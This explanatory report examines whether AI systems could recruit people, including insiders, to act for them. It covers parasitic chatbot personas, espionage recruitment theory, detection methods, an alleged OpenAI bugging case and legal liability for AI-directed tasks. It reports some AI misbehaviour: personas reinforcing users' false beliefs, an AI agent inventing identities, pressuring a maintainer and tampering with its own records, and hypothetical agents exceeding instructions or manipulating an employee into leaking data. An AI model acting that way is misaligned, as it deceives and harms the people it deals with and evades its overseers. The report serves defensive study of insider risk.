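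It is less clear that the projects came from the AI rather than its users. Lopez found only a few transcripts and had to infer most of what happened from public posts. In those transcripts, the user had often begun by pasting in a prompt meant to awaken a persona. A few personas opposed the spiral movement, seemingly mirroring users who opposed it too. These patterns are consistent with a chatbot that gives people what they ask for.

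But Lopez also found that most of these users weren't the sort of people who normally start such projects, and that people with very different interests ended up writing about the same themes. A user's wishes can't easily explain that. Most likely, users wanted to be part of something remarkable and the model supplied the details.

#### Parasites or good causes?

Lopez compares many of these personas to parasites because they reinforce a user's false beliefs and use that person to spread. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, says the personas differ from biological parasites in some important ways but argues that the comparison can still help make predictions.

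A commenter on Lopez's post objected that it described the texts at length but hardly mentioned what the users believed. The commenter argued that if the users thought sentient beings were in trouble, then posting on those beings' behalf was "misguided altruism". The commenter compared the post to a description of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions that Christians believe it.

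Lopez agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought the AI had also inflated their sense of their own importance. These users felt that a new era was coming and that they were special for being there at the start.

A user's motive could matter to someone trying to talk them out of a project. A person who wants to help a suffering being may stop on learning that the being's story is false, but a person who enjoys feeling chosen has more to lose from finding out. Lopez reports that users most often broke away after the AI told too blatant a lie, which suggests that many of them cared about the truth.

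### Would people knowingly help an AI?

Some people think that helping an AI could be the right thing to do. They argue that AI personas ask for much the same things as people do, such as friendship, freedom and a life that doesn't end when a chat closes, but have almost no way to get these things for themselves. If there is a real chance that the personas have feelings, they say, helping them is like helping anyone else in need. Lopez takes this view seriously and would rather not live in a civilization that can condemn such a being to permanent servitude.

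Lopez supports this with a rough calculation. There may have been 15.8 billion separate chats with GPT-4o, the model behind most of the personas, between April and early August 2025. Even if the instance in each chat counted for only 0.01% of a person, together they would matter as much as about 1.6 million people. Lopez has also acted on the personas' behalf by archiving the files that define them, so that someone might run them again.

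The weakest part of the argument is the evidence that the personas need help. Lopez believes that a model selects whichever persona best fits the conversation. If so, a user who hopes to meet a lonely, trapped mind is likely to get a persona that seems like one, and its pleas are weak evidence of what the model feels, if it feels anything. The calculation also relies on a guess about how much each instance matters and on counting every chat as a separate being.

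Supporters can reply that even a small chance of suffering justifies a favour that takes little effort, such as storing a file. This is reasonable for harmless favours, but not for ones that hurt someone else. We may owe help to a stranger in distress without owing them access to a friend's bank account. A user also can't be sure that the plea comes from an AI acting for itself, because a fraudster could easily instruct a chatbot to beg.

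Large numbers of people have already campaigned for an AI model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many users grieved as if a friend or lover had died, and their protests helped to bring it back within days. Lopez credits the model with inspiring the campaign, but people also protest when a company withdraws other products they like. The users' attachment was enough to make them campaign, and there is no sign that GPT-4o asked them to do anything.

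Those campaigners acted openly and broke no rules. Whether sympathy for an AI could lead someone to betray an employer is a separate question.

### Does the chatbot have a goal of its own?

Kremidas-Courtney argues that chatbots have in effect put millions of trained case officers on the street, because they mirror how people talk and validate what they think, as a good recruiter does, and never get tired. The techniques are similar, but a case officer uses them to get secret documents, while a companion app may use them only to keep the conversation going.

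One way to tell whether a recruiter or chatbot is pursuing a goal is to see what happens when the person hesitates. Recruiters with a goal try something else. When Kathryn, one of the money mules, had doubts, her recruiter put her in touch with fake colleagues, and Josh's recruiter threatened him. If the person changes plans, a chatbot that only echoes its user will go along with the new plan as readily as the old one. Chail's chatbot praised his assassination plan, objected to his dying and then agreed to a reunion in the afterlife, which doesn't look like the pursuit of any goal.

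In most known cases, the users brought their own aims, including those who believed in surveillance plots and those who wanted help with a love affair. The persona projects are harder to classify because the users wanted some kind of project, but the AI seems to have shaped what that project was.

The fundraising and petition experiments are clear examples of an AI pursuing a goal through other people, but researchers set the goal and it was a good one. In the AISI incident, an AI agent pressed a maintainer it didn't know to do something no human had asked for. It relied on invented identities rather than affection, and the maintainer refused. There is no well-documented case of an AI befriending someone to get them to commit a crime.

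A chatbot that only repeats a user's own ideas can still be dangerous, because someone who is planning violence may need only a little reassurance, and a chatbot can give it at any hour.

### Could an AI recruit a spy?

Two recent publications by people close to American intelligence appear to disagree about this. SCSP, an American think tank, argues that AI can now help with every step of the recruitment cycle. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that human intelligence will become more important as AI improves.

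SCSP illustrates its case with a fictional story, written by an AI and set in 2028. In it, a system called MARA notices that a foreign government researcher seems unhappy at work. It poses as a fellow specialist on a technical message board and chats with the researcher for a week. When the researcher agrees to keep talking, a human case officer takes over and arranges to meet. SCSP says an AI could manage hundreds of these early conversations at once.

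Even so, SCSP doesn't think AI can do the whole job. It says an algorithm can't build the trust that leads someone to betray their country, although elsewhere it describes an AI making small talk for months "until trust is established". It also wants a person to make the final decision to recruit. Among other things, it worries that a source who learned they had risked their life for a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating.

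Mulligan accepts that AI already rivals people at persuasion in some limited settings, and he wants case officers to use it when they prepare for meetings. He argues for human intelligence mostly because of its value once collected. He expects AI to make technical spying cheap for everyone, so a well-placed human source will offer an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Such a source can also help to sort real information from AI-generated fakes.

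His third argument is more relevant to recruitment. As AI gets better at tailoring messages to each reader, people will find it harder to tell whether a message convinces them because it is true or because it is cleverly written. Mulligan concludes that it is rational for them to put less trust in anything that doesn't reach them in person.

| Step in the cycle | What SCSP thinks AI can do | Mulligan's view |
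|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Search public, commercial and leaked data for people with access | AI will change this work |
| Assessing | Build a profile of someone's motives and weaknesses | AI can help to vet sources and screen people who volunteer |
| Developing | Chat with hundreds of people, then hand over to an officer | AI can advise the officer, but people should trust online contact less |
| Recruitment | Tailor and deliver the pitch, while a person makes the decision | AI can help the officer to prepare the pitch |
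| Handling | Give security advice, watch for stress and adjust payments | Meetings and hidden drop-off points will matter more |

SCSP and Mulligan barely disagree about finding and assessing people. Their main disagreement is over how much of the relationship an AI could conduct by itself. Neither offers data from real recruitments. SCSP relied on workshops, expert advice and published sources, while Mulligan says his article is about what people ought to do.

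People may not become as wary as Mulligan recommends. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. Their own participants were also largely unable to tell when a partner was making inaccurate claims. But people risk nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and someone considering treason has much better reasons to check who is writing.

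The dispute is also about long-term sources with access to secrets. It hardly applies to the low-level agents whom Russia hires after a short exchange of messages, since their recruiters make little effort to build trust. Mulligan deliberately leaves covert action out of his article. In a footnote, however, he imagines a surveillance system that has noticed a piece of litter where a spy might have left a message. The AI could advertise a small fee for someone nearby to look at it or photograph it, and wouldn't need to befriend them first.

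## What would an insider recruited by an AI look like?

There is no publicly documented case of an AI system recruiting an insider, someone who uses their authorised access against their own organisation. Research on fraudsters and spies still gives some idea of what to expect, although as far as anyone knows, the people studied acted for themselves or for other people.

### Why one employee can matter more than many strangers

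Ben-Ami Kadish was a mechanical engineer at a US Army weapons centre in New Jersey. Between 1979 and 1985, a science adviser at the Israeli consulate in New York phoned him with the titles of classified documents. Kadish took them home from the centre's library, and the adviser photographed them in his basement. He shared about 150 documents, some on nuclear weapons, according to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017). The FBI arrested him in 2008, 18 years after he retired.

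Strangers hired through an app could have photographed the centre's fence, but only an insider could have borrowed a document from its library. An insider is also harder to notice, because borrowing a document looks like part of the job.

Staff at technology companies may have access to data on millions of people. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees of giving Saudi officials non-public information about users, including critics of their government. A jury convicted one of the two, Abouammo, in 2022.

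### The fraud triangle

Donald Cressey, who found that embezzlers told themselves they had "only borrowed" the money, also proposed the best-known explanation of why trusted people steal. In this explanation, later called the *fraud triangle*, three conditions must all be present.

The first is pressure, which for Cressey meant a money problem the person feels unable to tell anyone about. The second is opportunity, meaning the person sees how to use their position to solve the problem in secret. The third is rationalization. A bookkeeper with a hidden gambling debt might notice that nobody checks small refunds, and tell herself she will pay the money back after the next payday. The theft would be much less likely if her husband knew about the debt or somebody checked the refunds.

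One later version of the fraud triangle, the fraud diamond, adds capability, because a person also needs the skill to carry out the fraud. For *Influencing Factors of Workplace Relationships on Neutralisation Techniques applied by White-Collar Criminals*, Sellmann (2022) interviewed 20 people about offences such as theft and claiming pay for hours they hadn't worked. The behaviour of bosses and colleagues often provoked feelings that made it easier for the interviewees to find an excuse.

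Cressey and Sellmann both interviewed only offenders. The triangle may describe them well, but we can't tell from their interviews how many honest employees also have a secret debt, a chance to steal and a way to justify it.

### The critical path

The fraud triangle lists conditions, while the *critical path* puts events in order. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe four stages that tend to come before a hostile act by an insider:

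1. The person has a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group.
2. They come under stress at work, at home or over money.
3. They behave in ways that worry others, for instance by breaking security rules or arguing with colleagues.
4. The organisation responds badly, either by doing nothing or by acting so harshly that it makes things worse.

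Shaw and Sellers apply this to Chelsea Manning, who gave a huge number of US government documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Manning had long-standing psychological difficulties and connections to hackers, and was having trouble in the army. The army reprimanded her for posting a video from inside a secure facility, and a supervisor recommended her discharge. After a violent episode, the army took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

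In one preliminary, unpublished analysis behind the model, 78% of insiders had experienced a bad event at work, such as a poor review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had experienced one before they handed over information. About 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention through worrying behaviour. However, Shaw and Sellers give no comparable figures for loyal employees, many of whom have also had a poor review or a difficult colleague.

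They admit that the ability to predict who will become an insider is "not well established". They also write that normal and well-adjusted people don't commit such acts, but this is hard to reconcile with one of their own examples. Thomas Dolce, an army employee, did most of his spying during the three years in which his wife was dying of cancer, and his mother had died suddenly about a year before the diagnosis. Those events would leave many well-adjusted people in a bad state.

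### What motivated American spies

Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they started. Researchers coded up to three motives for each person from public sources. The table, calculated from Herbig's counts, shows the share of people for whom each motive played any part.

| Motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
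|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Recognition or ego | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The study's summary gives a much lower figure for money in the latest period, 28%, but that is money's share of all the motives recorded. Most people in the group had more than one motive, so the figure understates how many wanted money.

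Ingratiation and recognition grew the most, and an AI could offer both. They were rarely the main reason, though. Ingratiation was the sole or primary motive for only 10% of the latest group, and recognition for 1%, compared with 37% for money and 35% for divided loyalties. An AI that had only praise to offer would probably need to find someone who was already in debt, angry or loyal to another cause. (Sympathy for the AI itself could become a new kind of divided loyalty, but nobody in the study had that motive.)

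Some of the growth may not be real. Researchers recorded an average of 1.5 motives per person in the earliest group and 2.0 in the latest, perhaps because the newer cases are better documented. The latest group also includes more people who leaked to the press or broke export laws, who may differ from traditional spies. Herbig also warns that spies tend to judge their own past intentions generously once they have been caught.

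Of the Americans who have started spying since 1990, 60% volunteered. An AI is therefore more likely to meet an insider who already has a plan than to persuade someone who has none. Chail, for example, had bought his crossbow before he met his chatbot. Of the spies in this group whose payment is known, 68% received nothing. They may still have wanted money, since across the whole study about half of the unpaid spies were intercepted before they could deliver anything.

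### An employee who confides in an AI

Suppose a database administrator at an insurance company talks to an AI system every day. She has missed a promotion, her father is ill, and she hasn't told her colleagues about either. The AI is trying to get the company's customer records. It may be a friendly companion app that a criminal set up for this purpose, or the company's own assistant departing from its instructions.

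Cressey's idea of a problem that the person can't share fits this situation well. People may tell a chatbot what they would be ashamed to tell a friend, so the AI could learn about the pressure before anyone else. This could help her, because a problem she has shared may be easier to solve honestly, and a well-behaved chatbot might suggest a debt adviser or encourage her to talk to her manager. An AI with a hostile goal could instead prolong her grievance by bringing up the promotion again and agreeing that the company doesn't deserve her.

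Her job provides the opportunity, so the AI doesn't need to create it. The AI might add capability by explaining how to copy records without slowing down the system. It could also supply the rationalization, for instance that the records will go to a journalist investigating unfair claims decisions. If she believes this, she knows she is leaking the records but doesn't realize she is stealing them.

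On the critical path, the AI would come in at the second stage, when she is under stress. The third stage might then barely be visible. Someone who complains to a chatbot every night may complain less at the office, and the AI could advise her to stay polite and not to raise the promotion again. If her employer doesn't notice the problem, it can't respond to it, well or badly.

She might also never become hostile. The AI could tell her that an auditor needs a copy of the records by noon. Security Magazine's *Inside the mind of an insider threat* points out that for people who cause harm through carelessness or outside manipulation, the critical path is far shorter and harder to observe. She would have no grudge and nothing to hide, so most of the warning signs in Shaw and Sellers's model would be missing.

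### Which steps would leave a trace?

Investigators often find spies through the spies' acquaintances. In the late 1990s, James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer, was trying to start a consulting business. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman he had met at a country club, suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, at $800 to $1,500 each. The friend worked for the Chinese government. Fondren never found another client. In 2001 he took a job with the US military that came with a Top Secret clearance, and classified information began to appear in his papers.

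The FBI came across Kuo because his name was in the address book of a suspect in another case. Agents followed him, tapped his phone and email, and put cameras in his rental cars. When they arrested him in 2008, he was visiting Fondren's house, which led them to look into Fondren.

An AI could also commission opinion papers, but it has no address book that the FBI could find, and it doesn't visit people's homes. The table compares the traces a human recruiter and an AI might leave. The right-hand column is based on reasoning alone, since there are no cases to check it against.

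| Step | Human recruiter | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | A meeting, a call or a foreign official's name | Ordinary use of a chatbot |
| Winning trust | Meals, trips and messages | Months of conversation logs |
| Reward | Cash or unexplained spending | Possibly nothing but praise |
| Instructions | Calls, emails or couriers | Conversation logs |
| Taking the records | Access logs | Access logs |
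| Handing them over | A courier or a hidden drop-off | An upload to an unfamiliar address |

A chatbot's logs could be far better evidence than investigators usually get. Kuo's conversations with Fondren at the country club are lost, but the logs could contain every compliment and request, with the time of each. They might show whether an excuse came before or after the act.

Establishing who holds the logs is harder. If the administrator uses the company's assistant, her employer probably has them. If she uses a personal account, the AI provider has them, and investigators will normally need a court order. A criminal who runs the companion app has no reason to keep them. If she runs a model on her own laptop, the only copy may be there. An AI agent might also tamper with its records, as the one in the AISI incident did.

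### The OpenAI engineer and the chatbot

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that he used AI tools to plan, but nobody alleges that an AI recruited him.

*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes court documents alleging that, about six weeks before the device appeared, Alfozan asked OpenAI's internal productivity tool which meeting rooms held six or more people and where external partners usually met. In late September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask for help building a continuous audio recorder and encrypting its memory card. The complaint does not charge her.

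On 30 September, staff found the device wrapped in toilet paper behind a television. OpenAI used its own models to identify the device and the person who planted it, and referred the matter to the FBI. According to a company statement quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026), there was no sign that the arrested worker had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Investigators could not recover any files from the memory card, so it isn't known whether the device recorded a conversation.

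Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The charge carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have since accused him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also claim that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

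Whether Alfozan was working for Saudi Arabia is disputed. A judge released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or work for a foreign state. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

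If the allegations are true, AI supplied the capability in the fraud diamond, while the pressure and the rationalization remain unknown. The logged prompts became important evidence, but the investigation seems to have begun when somebody looked behind a television. OpenAI had not told Gioino whether the earlier questions about meeting rooms set off any alert. An employee might ask any of those questions for ordinary reasons.

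### Has an AI ever recruited an insider?

Searches for a documented case mostly turn up material that uses "insider" to mean an AI agent. Security companies now use the word this way because an agent may hold a company's passwords and misuse them. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) uses it in the same sense. That problem is real, but it doesn't require an employee to do anything wrong.

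The closest known event is the AISI incident. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) singles it out because the AI agent tried, unprompted, to deceive real people. The maintainer could approve code, which an outsider could not do. But the agent was a stranger to the maintainer and did not try to turn them against the project.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no AI has recruited an insider. Companies don't like to publicise insiders, and an investigator who finds stolen records on an employee's laptop may have no reason to read months of conversations with a chatbot. Kadish was arrested 23 years after he stopped passing on documents, even though he had dealt with a person whom the FBI could identify.

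### How employers detect insiders

#### Reports by colleagues

Tips made up 22% of the known ways investigators detected the Americans in Herbig's latest group, though this figure is rough because much of the information is missing or deliberately vague. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2005 study of insider attacks on computer systems in banking and finance. In 31% of cases, other people knew specific details of the insider's plans, and in 64% of those cases, they included coworkers. A coworker could therefore have warned somebody in about one attack in five.

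Coworkers often don't report concerns about a colleague because they don't want to ruin the person's career, fear retaliation or think management favours the person. An AI could make reports even less likely by taking the place of the friend at work who would have heard about the plan. Colleagues could still notice other signs, such as the administrator asking about tables of data she has never needed before.

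#### Access monitoring

Access monitoring means recording who opens, copies or sends sensitive files and looking into anything unusual. It doesn't depend on how the insider was recruited, because an administrator stealing customer records has to copy them whether she is working for a spy, a criminal or an AI.

The evidence that monitoring catches insiders is weaker than it appears. Surveillance accounts for 36% of the known detection methods in Herbig's latest group, more than any other method. But in the Kuo case, surveillance meant following people the FBI already suspected. Herbig counts discoveries through video or internet monitoring under "other", a category that makes up only 17% and also includes failed polygraph tests. After the OpenAI arrest, researchers called for tighter limits on what employees can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*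 (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Such limits work even if nobody is watching the logs.

#### Two-person approval

Under a two-person rule, one employee can't complete a sensitive action alone. If an insurance company required a second administrator to approve any large export of customer records, the AI would have to win over or deceive two people. If one employee in 100 would go along with the AI, and the two decide independently, the chance that both agree is one in 10,000.

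In practice, two approvals are seldom independent. A busy colleague may click "approve" because he trusts the insider, and an AI that can talk to both of them can give them matching stories. The AISI incident is encouraging because the maintainer's approval served as a second check and held, but it is also a warning because the AI agent responded by pressuring the maintainer. None of the studies here measured how often two-person approval stops insiders, so the case for it rests mostly on logic.

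#### Support for staff under stress

An employer could offer loans, leave or confidential counselling to employees in difficulty. This would address the pressure in the fraud triangle and the second stage of the critical path. It would also give them somewhere other than a chatbot to take a problem they have been hiding.

Shaw and Sellers state that a successful intervention can take people off the path, but they don't report how often this happens. No one can count the people who would have become spies without a counselling service. Such a service is still easy to defend, because it also helps the people who would never have harmed their employer, and they are most of its users.

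### Does surveillance create the grievance it looks for?

Employees who feel watched may conclude that their employer doesn't trust them and come to resent it, and resentment is one of the motives employers are trying to detect. Disgruntlement was a motive for 30% of the people in Herbig's latest group.

This objection has some support. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. They also report that dismissed employees were responsible for more than 80% of incidents in a set of sabotage cases involving critical infrastructure. But many of those employees may have had a grudge before they lost their jobs, and the hacker had an obvious interest in blaming someone else.

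These examples involve insulting treatment and dismissal, not routine monitoring. Sellmann's interviews likewise suggest that people react to how their bosses behave. An alert that applies to every large export, including the chief executive's, doesn't single anybody out, and neither does a two-person rule. A security officer who questions the administrator because she seems unhappy is singling her out, and the suspicion will usually be wrong, since very few unhappy employees turn against their employer.

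Reading employees' conversations with AI systems is the most difficult case. It is the measure most likely to catch an AI recruiter, because the recruitment would be in the text, but it is also the most intrusive, because the conversations may cover an illness or a marriage. Employees who know that someone reads their conversations have a good reason to move to private accounts on their own phones. The employer would then lose the one trace that an AI recruiter leaves and a human recruiter usually doesn't.

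## Is the person who carries out the task legally responsible?

People who help commit a crime for an AI system are usually guilty if they knew what they were taking part in, and for some crimes suspicion is enough. If somebody deceived them, courts normally blame the deceiver instead. This approach works when a criminal is using an AI agent, but it does not work when no human intended the crime.

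### What a recruit has to know

Most serious crimes require both an act and a *mental element*, meaning what the person intended, knew or suspected at the time. Someone who takes a stranger's laptop by mistake isn't guilty of theft, because they didn't intend to steal it.

Some crimes require intention, but recklessness is enough for others. In England and Wales, a person is *reckless* if they know there is a risk and unreasonably take it anyway. A recruit who lights a fire beside a warehouse for a video, knowing that it might spread, could be guilty of arson even if they didn't want the building to burn.

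Under English law, someone who helps another person commit a crime is guilty only if they know at least its essential facts, according to *Johnson v Youden*, a ruling that Krook cites. They don't have to know the reason for the crime, so a recruit can be guilty without knowing the purpose of a task. The men who burned the London warehouse for Dylan Earl didn't know about the Russian connection, but they knew they were committing arson.

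An *innocent agent* is someone who carries out a criminal act without the mental element, often because another person has deceived them. Courts treat the innocent agent as the other person's instrument. *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to Australia's federal criminal code from the Attorney-General's Department, illustrates this with an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse didn't use it, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

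American courts apply the same principle. In West Virginia, *State v. Bailey* (1908) describes the deceived person as "neither principal nor accessory, nor guilty of any crime or offense". In Virginia, a man sold farm equipment he didn't own to an innocent buyer, who took it away. The state's supreme court upheld the seller's conviction for larceny in *McAlevy v. Commonwealth* (2005), although he hadn't moved the equipment himself.

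This helps answer a worry about task splitting. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a July 2026 commentary by an Iranian lawyer, imagines a stalker who tells an AI agent to find out everything about someone's daily routine. The agent pays one person to note when the target leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to check which car is parked outside a house. The lawyer asks whom a prosecutor could blame. If the watching amounts to a crime, the obvious person to blame is the stalker, who wanted all of it done. Under the Australian rule, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove the three workers innocent.

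But the rule requires a person with a guilty mind who intentionally caused the workers to act as they did. If the police can't identify the stalker, or the AI agent came up with the surveillance by itself, the rule protects the workers and no one else is held responsible.

### When not asking counts as knowing

Courts in many countries don't let people escape liability through *wilful blindness*, which means strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately not confirming it. Under the US Supreme Court's test, set out in a 2011 patent case that borrowed from criminal law, the person must believe there is a high probability that the fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Krook expects that a recruit with a "don't ask questions" approach could be guilty on this basis.

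A recruit who never thought to ask isn't wilfully blind, but it can be hard to tell whether someone deliberately avoided asking, as with the money mules.

A money mule in England and Wales can be convicted without knowing that the money comes from crime, because the main offences in the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 also cover people who only suspect it. The suspicion needn't be strong, but a vague feeling of unease isn't enough. US federal money laundering law generally requires knowledge, so wilful blindness matters more there.

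In *R v GH* (2015), the UK Supreme Court dealt with a case much like that of the student who considers opening an account for $40. A man had opened two bank accounts and let a fraudster take control of them. The fraudster used them to collect payments for car insurance that didn't exist. The court held that the man's conduct could be money laundering even though the accounts were empty at first, because the money became criminal property when the victims paid it in. "It's an empty account" is therefore a poor defence for someone who suspects what the account is for.

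A mule who claims ignorance may mean ignorance of the facts or of the law. Linda had looked up how contractors get paid and thought her translation job was genuine, so she had a good claim not to have suspected anything. Her claim would have been much weaker if she had kept forwarding payments after recognising her job in the Home Office survey. A mule who suspects that money is stolen but doesn't know it is illegal to pass it on has no defence, since ignorance of the law is not normally an excuse.

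These rules apply whether the requester is a human or an AI. There may be better evidence when the requester is an AI, though, because a recruit who asks it whether a job is legal and then ignores a worrying answer leaves a record of their suspicion.

Such records are open to interpretation. In a 2026 trial over the Palisades fire in California, prosecutors used the defendant's conversations with ChatGPT, including a question about whether he could be held responsible for a fire started by a fallen cigarette. He denied starting the fire. According to TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs* (2026), the jury split 10–2 in his favour and the judge declared a mistrial.

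### Where responsibility runs out

Krook, who writes mainly about UK law, opens with three scenarios in which it is unclear whom to charge. The table gives his conclusions. In every scenario, the AI can't be guilty because it isn't a legal person.

| Scenario | The user | The AI's developer | The recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | Not liable, because they didn't intend a crime | Not liable, because they didn't foresee it | Liable if they knew |
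| The user is anonymous and their intent is unknown | Can't be identified | Unlikely to be liable | Liable if they knew |
| A team of AI agents hires people | Liable if they intended a crime | Very unlikely to be liable | Liable if they knew |

#### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

The debt-collecting AI agent from the photograph example belongs in the first row. Suppose it hires someone to talk their way into the tenant's office and remove documents, and tells the recruit that the client owns them. The recruit may be acting honestly, and the company that owns the AI agent didn't want a break-in, so there may be nobody to prosecute for the tenant's loss.

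If the recruit suspected a theft, they could be the only person guilty of anything. That would be odd, since the company wanted the debt paid and the recruit wanted perhaps $100.

If the company learned what had happened but kept the documents and used them against the tenant, it could no longer claim that the AI agent had acted alone. Likewise, the user in Krook's pyramid scheme example would be much easier to prosecute if they left the scheme running and kept the profits. The gap is therefore widest for crimes that are over before any human finds out.

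#### An anonymous user

The problem in the second row is partly a lack of evidence. A hidden user who ordered a burglary is as guilty as one whose name is known. But if investigators have neither the name nor the AI's logs, they can't tell whether someone ordered the burglary or the AI agent departed from its instructions.

The recruit may be the only human the police can find, and Krook points out that this gives them a strong incentive to find a way to hold the recruit responsible. The recruit may also be the best witness. Krook imagines an AI agent telling a recruit that its human asked for one thing but it has decided on another. That statement would be valuable evidence if true, but it could be as false as Luna's claim about the lease.

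#### A team of AI agents

In the third row, a user gives a goal to one AI agent, which passes parts of it to other agents, and those agents hire people. Krook compares the arrangement to terrorist cells, in which each branch knows only its own part. A user who set up the agents to commit a crime is still liable, however many layers there are. If the user's goal was lawful, the crime may have come from an interaction between agents that nobody predicted. The agents may also run on models from several companies, so each developer can blame the others.

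#### How big is the gap?

Krook adds two more scenarios, one with a user who deliberately gets an AI to help with a crime and one with a group of users who have no clear leader. He then counts the outcomes for four parties in all five scenarios. Of these 20 outcomes, the party is clearly liable in one, might be liable in ten, and isn't liable in nine.

These figures overstate the gap. Five of the nine are the AI itself, which no court can convict today. Another is the anonymous user, who escapes because nobody can find them. The count also doesn't measure how common each scenario will be. On present evidence, criminals who use an AI agent as a go-between seem more likely than AI agents that invent crimes, and the law can already deal with those criminals if the police find them.

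### Would strict liability make recruits more careful?

*Strict liability* means that a person is liable for what they did even if they neither intended harm nor acted carelessly. Krook proposes it for users and recruits where the risks are common knowledge. In his detailed discussion of recruits, however, he would keep the requirement that they know about the crime. He thinks courts may also develop a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with an AI agent. His example is a recruit who accepts a huge transfer of money without checking anything.

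A court might well find that Linda's checks amounted to reasonable care, but under strict liability they wouldn't help her.

A serious argument for the stricter rule is that wilful blindness is hard to prove. A recruit who asks nothing is harder to convict than one who asks and gets a suspicious answer, and strict liability would remove the advantage of not asking. Krook also expects it to encourage vigilance and deter others, as it does for companies that handle dangerous chemicals.

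But a recruit can't inspect the requester's plan the way a chemical company can inspect its tanks. A rule that rewards asking questions makes sense only if the answers are reliable, and if the photographer asked what the picture was for, the burglar could lie.

The law also can't deter people from taking a risk they don't know about. Most people in the British poll described earlier didn't recognise that the "money transfer agent" job was illegal. If a court treated this risk as common knowledge, it would punish many people for not knowing something most of the public doesn't know. Those people would often be short of money, while the person who deceived them might be in another country.

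Strict liability could even help criminals. A recruit who realises halfway through a task that something is wrong can currently go to the police and explain. If recruits were guilty regardless of what they knew, they would have a good reason to keep quiet.

It seems fairer to impose a duty of care only for a few risky tasks, such as moving money or opening accounts for strangers. Recruits would be liable if they ignored an obvious warning, but not if they made sensible checks. This would do little about errands like the photograph, where there is nothing suspicious to check.

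#### Users and developers

The case for strict liability is stronger when applied to users, because they choose the AI agent, write its instructions and can limit what it spends. Krook suggests borrowing from the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal in England and Wales can be liable for the damage it does without being at fault. That liability is to compensate the victim, not to punish the keeper. It seems reasonable to make the company in the debt example pay for the tenant's losses even if nobody there deserves a criminal record. Krook admits that his version might still depend on whether the user knew the AI agent was dangerous, which would be hard to show if it had never misbehaved before.

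He also considers a new offence of deliberately bypassing an AI model's safety measures, but recognises that it could apply to researchers who do this to find weaknesses. For developers, he proposes strict liability when their AI agents cause society-wide harm. He also wants courts to infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian courts can. A company that released an AI agent without proper testing might then count as reckless, even if no single employee was.

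Krook rejects punishing the AI itself. If a court banned one copy of an AI agent, its user could open a new chat and start again.

### Who is the employer when an AI does the hiring?

Most recruits will never face a criminal charge, but many may want to know who owes them money. An AI agent can't be a party to a contract. According to the JURIST commentary, the other party could be the platform, the agent's developer or whichever company holds the account. RentAHuman says that AI agents "hire" and "manage" workers, which leaves it unclear who the other party is.

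The commentary's best suggestion is to look at who actually has control rather than who appears in the paperwork. The idea comes from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 described a company with no humans in it. For most postings, the person in control would be the account's owner, who chose the goal and supplied the money.

Whether the worker is an employee is a separate question, and courts disagree about it even for human-run companies. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers" entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company closely controlled their work. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. France's top court reversed its earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app.

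The JURIST commentary argues that AI agents strengthen the case for classifying workers as employees because they specify tasks exactly. This is plausible for someone who takes orders from an AI every day, but less so for someone who runs a single errand. A customer who orders a cake with precise instructions for the icing doesn't become the baker's employer. The photographer who spends an hour on a $25 job would probably count as self-employed in most countries.

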